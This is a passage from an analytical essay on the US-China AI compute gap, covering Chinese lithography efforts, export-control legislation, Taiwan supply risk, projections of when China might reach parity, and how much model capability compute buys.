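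The Feynman figure assumes that both layers use the newest process, but Nvidia may make one or both on an older process to save money. Feynman could also be delayed, as Nvidia's largest Rubin Ultra racks reportedly have been. But even if Feynman were two years late, it would arrive in the same year as the first folded Ascend.

### Chinese lithography machines

The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine, in October 2026. The company says that 90% of the source's components are Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of about 250 watts or more. Since a wafer needs a certain dose of light, a 15-watt source would take around 17 times as long to expose it as a 250-watt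 source.

James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, describes a Chinese EUV prototype that had not made any chips by August. To go from a prototype to volume production, Chinese companies would have to:

- raise the power of the light source and keep it stable through months of continuous use;
- build precise mirrors and a vacuum system, because air and glass absorb EUV light;
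- move wafers quickly while aligning each layer to within a few nanometers;
- develop masks and light-sensitive coatings that work with EUV;
- make complete chips with good yields, then build dozens of identical machines.

Companies can work on several of these steps at once, but the last one has to wait for the others. If the light source is ready in 2029 to 2031, as its maker hopes, volume production of chips would come later. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks the announcements may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that restrictions are pointless. State-funded projects also need to show results. These motives don't prove that the technology is bad, but they are reasons to wait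 for finished chips before treating an announcement as a breakthrough.

China is further along with DUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move toward limited commercial use, and *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (DIGITIMES, 2026) names state-backed SMEE, Huawei and several rivals as the main companies behind the effort. But James puts China's output at five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML.

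Five machines would add a small but not negligible amount of capacity. If, for illustration, each machine exposed 100 wafers an hour, ran 70% of the time, and had to expose each wafer 40 times, the five could support about 6,300 finished wafers a month. An advanced industry that processes 100,000 wafers a month would need about 80 machines, which would take 16 years to build at the current rate of five a year. To reach that scale sooner, China would have to build many more machines each year, all precise enough for multi-patterning.

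For now, China can get more out of the foreign machines it already has. The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers, which let them sustain 7 nm production without new restricted machines.

### Tighter or looser controls

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would make those upgrades and repairs much harder. It would restrict the most important tools, including immersion DUV machines, throughout China instead of only at certain factories, and ban servicing controlled machines at advanced factories. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*. If they missed that deadline, Washington could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American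 parts or rely on American technology.

The ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales, because China has already bought so much equipment. The Select Committee reports that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Those machines need spare parts, software updates and repairs to keep running. If SMIC lost that support, its output could fall within a few years, long before Chinese toolmakers could replace the machines.

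The Dutch government opposes the bill because it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies can export. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML also argues that a ban would help China develop its own equipment faster, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports a study that reached a similar conclusion about earlier controls. ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is plausible over ten years or more. Before 2030, losing ASML's support would probably reduce China's output by far more than any extra Chinese machines could add.

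The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress aims to pass by the end of 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said in early December that it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Even if it passed in December, the 150 days would last until about the end of May. China could also retaliate. It has about 90% of the rare earths used to make chips, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026).

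Looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help China sooner than looser controls on chipmaking machines, because a shortage of HBM limits Huawei now. But even with the huge supply of foreign memory in Epoch AI's smuggling scenario for 2028, Huawei's output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Legal imports would also have to come from the three foreign suppliers that Nvidia uses, none of which could meet demand in 2026.

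The research firm Rhodium Group has modeled looser and tighter controls on chips and remote access, rather than on chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, which can include chips abroad:

| American lead | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip production | 2030, strong growth |
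|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese companies renting from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

American policy matters most if Chinese production grows slowly. In that case, the US lead in 2030 would be 17-fold with strict controls and 5-fold with looser ones. With strong Chinese production, it would be 5-fold and 3-fold, respectively. Rhodium expects neither policy to last and considers an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two most likely.

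Rhodium's strong-growth case seems more favorable to China than Epoch AI's optimistic memory case. If 72% of Nvidia's 2028 output went to the United States, the US share would be 4 to 6 times Huawei's 2030 output in Epoch AI's case. But Rhodium's ratios cover all installed compute, and the two countries would have added most of it when China was further behind.

The gap could also narrow if American data center construction slows, which some analysts expect as a result of the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections. Hsiao (2026), in *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports*, reports that a slowdown could hurt China's economy more than it helps China strategically, because American data centers buy so much of the hardware that China exports.

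### A disruption of Taiwan's factories

A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would reduce the supply of American AI chips far more than the supply of Chinese ones. In 2022, Taiwan had 92% of the world's manufacturing capacity for the most complex logic chips and the United States had none, according to a study cited by ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, but Lawfare still describes virtually all leading AI chips as Taiwanese.

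Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. China's factories assemble a large share of the world's electronics, which probably explains much of its exposure. Epoch AI used input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other and let researchers trace a chip into a circuit board, the board into a car or machine, and the machine into the industries that use it. It then modeled a shock to Taiwan's production and a separation of the U.S. and Chinese supply chains.

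That finding covers semiconductors throughout the economy, where a missing one-dollar controller can stop a car factory, and it does not apply to AI chips. Huawei gets the logic dies for its newest AI chips from SMIC, while Nvidia and Google depend on TSMC. If Taiwan's production stopped, the supply of new American AI chips would fall to what other factories could make, but Huawei could continue production with Chinese dies and memory. Even at its present output, Huawei could then make more new compute than Nvidia.

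*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* similarly argues that a war would probably cut everyone off from Taiwan's chips but disrupt Chinese chipmaking less, because it would be hard to stop Chinese factories without bombing them. It also argues that China would probably gain little by capturing TSMC, whose advantage depends on engineers who might not cooperate. However, Chinese chipmakers still need foreign spare parts and memory, and a blockade could cut off both. Their output might stay steady for months and then fall as machines broke down.

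The United States would still have a large lead in existing chips. By the end of 2026 it should have about 30 million H100e, based on Epoch AI's national shares and Nvidia's output for the year. Huawei would need over 30 years to make that many at its 2026 rate, but only about two at the rate in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030. A disruption would therefore threaten the American lead much more if it came after China had solved its memory problem. The United States would also have more chips by then, but chips wear out and become obsolete, and it would have trouble replacing them.

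The cost of a war over Taiwan should deter Beijing. Bloomberg Economics (2026) does not consider war imminent, but estimates that one between the United States and China would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output. A confidential industry study from 2022, described in a post on SemiWiki, estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce American output by 11%, and China's by more.

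The 2.7-fold exposure therefore matters more to whether China would start a war than to who would have more AI chips afterward. Export controls weaken this deterrent somewhat, as Lawfare points out, because China has less to lose in Taiwan if it can't buy the best chips made there. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* suggests that American dependence on Taiwan could give China an advantage, and concludes that Washington would have few good options unless factories had been built beforehand.

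### Solar panels, batteries and older chips

China has repeatedly started behind foreign companies in an industry and come to dominate it, most famously in solar panels and batteries. It may be doing the same in older kinds of chips. *Chained to China* (2025), a report from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that a surge in Chinese production could drive other makers of these chips out of business. People who expect China to catch up quickly in AI chips think the same combination of state money, a huge home market and experience will work again.

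Some of those conditions already exist. Export controls and Beijing's own import restrictions give Chinese designers customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia, and Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Chinese companies are also improving at other steps of chipmaking. James reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition equipment, though this is a modest achievement because KLA specializes in inspection. However, the Select Committee finds that Chinese toolmakers trail foreign leaders in most of the equipment categories that advanced chips require.

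The comparison with solar is weakest for equipment. Chinese makers of solar panels and older chips could buy foreign production machines while they learned to make their own. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it will not sell them to China. A company can also sell slightly worse solar panels by charging less, but an older AI chip needs more electricity and memory for the same work, and Nvidia's chips improve too quickly for a fixed design to stay competitive for long.

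Epoch AI's optimistic case requires China's HBM capacity to grow 18-fold in the four years to the end of 2030. Even during China's solar boom, annual installations grew almost sixfold in four years, from about 55 GW in 2021 to 315 GW in 2025. Fast growth is easier from a small base, so this comparison does not rule out the optimistic case, but such growth would be exceptional even by Chinese standards.

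The comparison with solar works better for AI products that do not need the most advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that focusing on today's data centers makes the United States look stronger than it is and overlooks markets that China could win, such as raw materials, network equipment and devices that run AI. China could also sell large numbers of cheap chips for running trained models, since a slower chip with enough memory is often adequate for that work. These sales would not give China as much total compute as the United States, but they would bring Chinese companies the kind of revenue and manufacturing experience that helped them in solar.

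## How long could the American compute lead last?

The American lead in total compute will probably last into the 2030s. China has about as much compute now as the United States had two years ago, and its stock is growing more slowly. The lead will matter most if AI soon speeds up its own development. It gives the United States a smaller advantage in the quality of its models than in compute, because new methods reach China more easily than chips do.

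### Turning a ratio into years

Suppose the United States has R times as much compute as China, and the American stock grows g-fold each year. China then has as much compute as the United States had

ln R / ln g

years ago, where ln is the natural logarithm. With Epoch AI's national shares of 72% and 10%, R is 7.2. Growth has slowed since 2023, so the same ratio now represents more time:

| Growth rate used for g | Source | China's lag |
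|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year, trend since 2022 | Emberson | 1.7 years |
| 2.6-fold, growth in capacity over the past year | Epoch AI | 2.1 years |
| 2.5-fold a year, new compute sold each quarter since 2024 | Epoch AI | 2.2 years |

The last rate describes additions rather than the stock, but if additions grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. The calculation also assumes that the American stock has grown as fast as the world's. Errors in the national shares have a limited effect on the estimated lag. At 2.5-fold annual growth, China is 1.8 years behind if the true ratio of American to Chinese computing power is 5, and 2.5 years behind if it is 10.

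China could take more than two years to reach today's American compute, even if it is now two years behind. The United States should have about 30 million H100e at the end of 2026. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, China would not have that much until about 2030 or 2031.

### When could China catch up?

If China's stock grows c-fold a year, the American lead shrinks by a factor of c/g each year. The two stocks are equal after

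ln R / ln(c/g)

years. With fourfold growth in China and threefold growth in the United States, that takes about seven years. If China's stock grows no faster than the American one, it never happens.

| Years until parity | US stock grows 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 8.8 | never | never |
| 3-fold | 4.9 | 10.8 | never |
| 4-fold | 2.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

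China's stock of computing power is growing more slowly in 2026 than any row of this table assumes. China started the year with about 2 million H100e. Chinese designers will add about 1.1 million, and legal imports up to 0.1 million. If smugglers also bring in as much as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, the total will reach about 3.7 million, which is less than double. The American stock will more than double, from about 14 million to 30 million or more. The American stock would therefore go from about 7 times China's to between 8 and 10 times, depending on how much smuggling there is.

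China could fall further behind after that if Huawei can get only Chinese-made memory. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. To catch up, China would have to make far more memory.

Neither country could keep up the growth rates in the seven-year example. Fourfold annual growth for seven years would give China about 33 billion H100e. Even if chips became 40% more efficient each year, running them would take about 6,500 GW, more than all of China's power plants can produce today. Money is a limit too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so fast growth cannot continue for long unless AI transforms the economy.

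Slower growth in both countries would not necessarily delay parity, because the time needed to close a given gap depends only on the ratio of China's annual growth factor to America's (c/g). If China's stock doubled each year while the American one grew 1.5-fold, parity would still take seven years. But because the American stock would grow more slowly, a sevenfold gap would put China almost five years behind instead of two.

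Published forecasts imply very different dates. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, assumes that the United States has 87% of the world's compute in 2026 and China 11%, according to *Compute Forecast*, an analysis that focuses on Europe's share. By 2030 those shares become 84% and almost 16%. The table extends that trend, and the trends in Rhodium Group's four cases, beyond 2030:

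| Forecast | US lead at the start | US lead in 2030 | Parity if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium, looser controls, strong Chinese production | 7 times (2027) | 3 times | about 2034 |
| Rhodium, strict controls, strong Chinese production | 12 times (2027) | 5 times | about 2035 |
| Rhodium, looser controls, weak Chinese production | 7 times (2027) | 5 times | about 2044 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times (2026) | 5 times | about 2046 |
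| Rhodium, strict controls, weak Chinese production | 12 times (2027) | 17 times | never |

These dates are extrapolations, and neither group forecast them. A Chinese EUV machine could bring parity forward, and a slump in Chinese chip production could delay it. But none of the forecasts has China catching up by 2030, and the strength of Chinese production affects the date more than American policy does.

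### Could China pool its chips?

National totals can mislead because no single company uses all of a country's chips. Competing laboratories, cloud customers and ordinary internet services share American compute. A government that gathered most of its country's chips into one project could match a leading American company even if its country had far less compute in total than the United States.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading American laboratory used at the end of 2025:

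| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's compute was 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the time, and almost equal to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk found inside China a few months later. China could therefore have equipped one project the size of OpenAI, but only by using nearly every AI chip in the country. Such a project might have had more compute for research than OpenAI, which used about half of its chips to serve customers.

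In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that "national compute totals are not what matter" and that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to keep up. He thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and could later match clusters of 300,000 to 1 million chips.

China's largest known sites are still far smaller than that. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has less than 5% of the compute in China. China may be able to build a larger cluster, but its companies have so far spread their chips over many sites.

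China's government launched the National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022 to connect data centers across the country so they can share computing power. Such a network can send separate jobs to wherever chips are free, but it is much less useful for a single training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

Beijing would also face commercial and legal obstacles to requisitioning companies' chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance need their chips to run their own products, and would have to cut services if Beijing took them. More than a third of the compute that Chinese companies use is in other countries, where Beijing can't requisition it. Smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute inside China, and their owners have reasons to hide them.

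Chinese data centers also contain many types of chip. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and a training run that combined them with Nvidia's would be only as fast as the slowest chips. But a large project can still use mixed hardware. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia at many sites. Much of AI research consists of separate experiments, and each can run on one type of chip in one place.

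*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, assumes that Beijing overcomes these obstacles. In the same group's *Why America Wins*, China has 15% of the world's compute and starts concentrating it in 2026, eventually giving a single national project 10% of the world total. The leading American company has 15 to 20%, so the United States keeps a modest lead even though it barely pools its own compute.

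China's actual share is now smaller than the scenario assumes. If Beijing pooled two-thirds of a 10% share, its project would have just under 7% of the world's compute, and an American leader with 15 to 20% would have two to three times as much.

Pooling also becomes less effective the longer China waits, because the leading American laboratories' compute is growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Another fourfold increase would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, twice as much as all of China. Epoch AI calculates that if the two largest laboratories started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at their recent pace, their share would double in two and a half years. Eventually they would have no more compute to take over from other companies and could grow only as fast as chip production.

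### Why the timing of advanced AI matters

People who expect AI to transform the world soon tend to value today's lead most. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems start doing AI research and rapidly improve their successors. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants tighter export controls to keep the United States ahead until then. The company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on that. By 2028, China could add only the chips that factories already built or under construction can make.

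There is some evidence that AI development is speeding up. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent assessment by the research group METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI assistance makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%, because engineering is just one part of research. That is far from an intelligence explosion, although the effect could grow quickly as AI takes over more of the work.

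If AI progress sped up, a lead of the same length would matter more. At twice the current speed, a laboratory six months behind would trail by as much progress as a laboratory a year behind does now. Research also needs compute for experiments and for running the AI systems that carry them out, so a country with seven times as many chips could do much more of it.

If progress takes a decade or more, China has time to build factories, develop its own machines and train engineers. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in testimony to Congress that export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up Chinese chip development in the medium and long term (Chan, 2026). He cited figures from the research firm IDC showing that domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more. Huawei and its Chinese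 rivals have found customers, but the change in market share exaggerates their growth because import restrictions also reduced Nvidia's sales.

Others think that time could favor the United States. Harithas expected a single leading model to require millions of chips by 2030, more than China could gather from smuggled, modified and domestic ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggested that export controls might have more effect as training clusters grew. Both arguments depend on training runs continuing to grow very quickly. If the largest laboratories run into limits on money or chip production within a few years, as Epoch AI thinks they may, the computing power China would need to match them would grow more slowly.

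Chan also told Congress that Beijing's goal was to use AI throughout the economy, in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, rather than to achieve AGI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but national policy emphasizes cheap, efficient models and robots, which suit China's strengths in manufacturing. Chan said the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered.

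If Chan is right, Beijing has little reason to take chips from its companies for one giant project, since that would leave fewer for everyone else. But spreading AI through an economy takes compute too. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that a country with ten times as much compute can employ about ten times as many. China can partly make up for having less compute by using small models that run on phones, cars and robots, which don't need the most advanced chips.

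China has been more successful at spreading its models than at making money from them. Chan reports that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Yet China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The American companies can put much of what they earn into more compute, so winning paying customers also helps them compete in building AI.

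### How much capability does compute buy?

Chan said in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by "several months or more". RAND had overestimated China in expecting it to match American models in 2025, but the gap in models is still much shorter than the two-year gap in compute.

Better algorithms explain part of the difference. They let a laboratory get the same result with less compute, and they spread through published papers, open models and people who change jobs. Suppose that algorithms account for a share s of AI progress, that growth in compute accounts for the rest, and that China gets every new algorithm immediately. A compute gap of R then puts Chinese models behind by

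(1 − s) × ln R / ln g

years. Aschenbrenner thinks algorithms contribute at least half of progress. With s at one half, the two-year gap in compute becomes about 13 months in models. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that the share is perhaps 60 to 80%, which would reduce the gap to between 5 and 10 months.

That fits Chan's estimate well, but the match may be partly luck. Chinese laboratories don't get every algorithm immediately, which should lengthen the gap, but they also learn directly from American models, which shortens it. The formula also compares whole countries, although a model depends on the compute of the company that makes it.

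Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

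China already has enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If Horinger's chips reached 30% of their peak speed, the rate Huawei reported for a smaller cluster, the run would take about 24 days. At half that efficiency, it would take about seven weeks. So a shortage of chips for a single run can't be what keeps China from training a model like most of the 2026 Claudes.

Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, discusses what Kaplan's figure means for attempts to control AI by monitoring large data centers. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions, which he thinks probably include the newest and most capable Claude models.

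A Chinese laboratory would also need Anthropic's methods to get the same result from 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Finding such methods takes many experiments, most of which never lead to a finished product, so more compute helps a laboratory even when its final training run is small. RAND compares a laboratory with little compute to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one excellent product but can't try out as many others or make them in bulk.

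Some methods also help laboratories more if they have more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that copied the method would benefit less if it could only do small runs. This disadvantage is probably modest for China. If the benefit in Davidson's example grew steadily with scale, seven times as much compute would make the method only about 25% more valuable.

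Chinese laboratories can also learn from American models through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to this practice, loopholes in export controls and the talent of Chinese researchers. Chan agrees that distillation is a serious problem but says it can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese researchers have made innovations of their own. His account is more convincing because distillation doesn't explain new designs such as DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computation.

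Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. A company can copy answers only from a model that it can use, so it has to wait until an American company releases one. If American companies kept their best models private for longer, distillation would do less to close the gap.

If China stole an American model's weights, the gap in model quality would close at once. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal an AI system capable of doing research and use it to start its own intelligence explosion. But China would still need chips to run the system. With seven times as much compute, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one, and perhaps more because its chips have better software. Since both countries would have equally good models, the difference in compute would matter more. Aschenbrenner thinks China could still move faster if it took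 fewer safety precautions, especially if American laboratories slowed down to check that their systems were safe.
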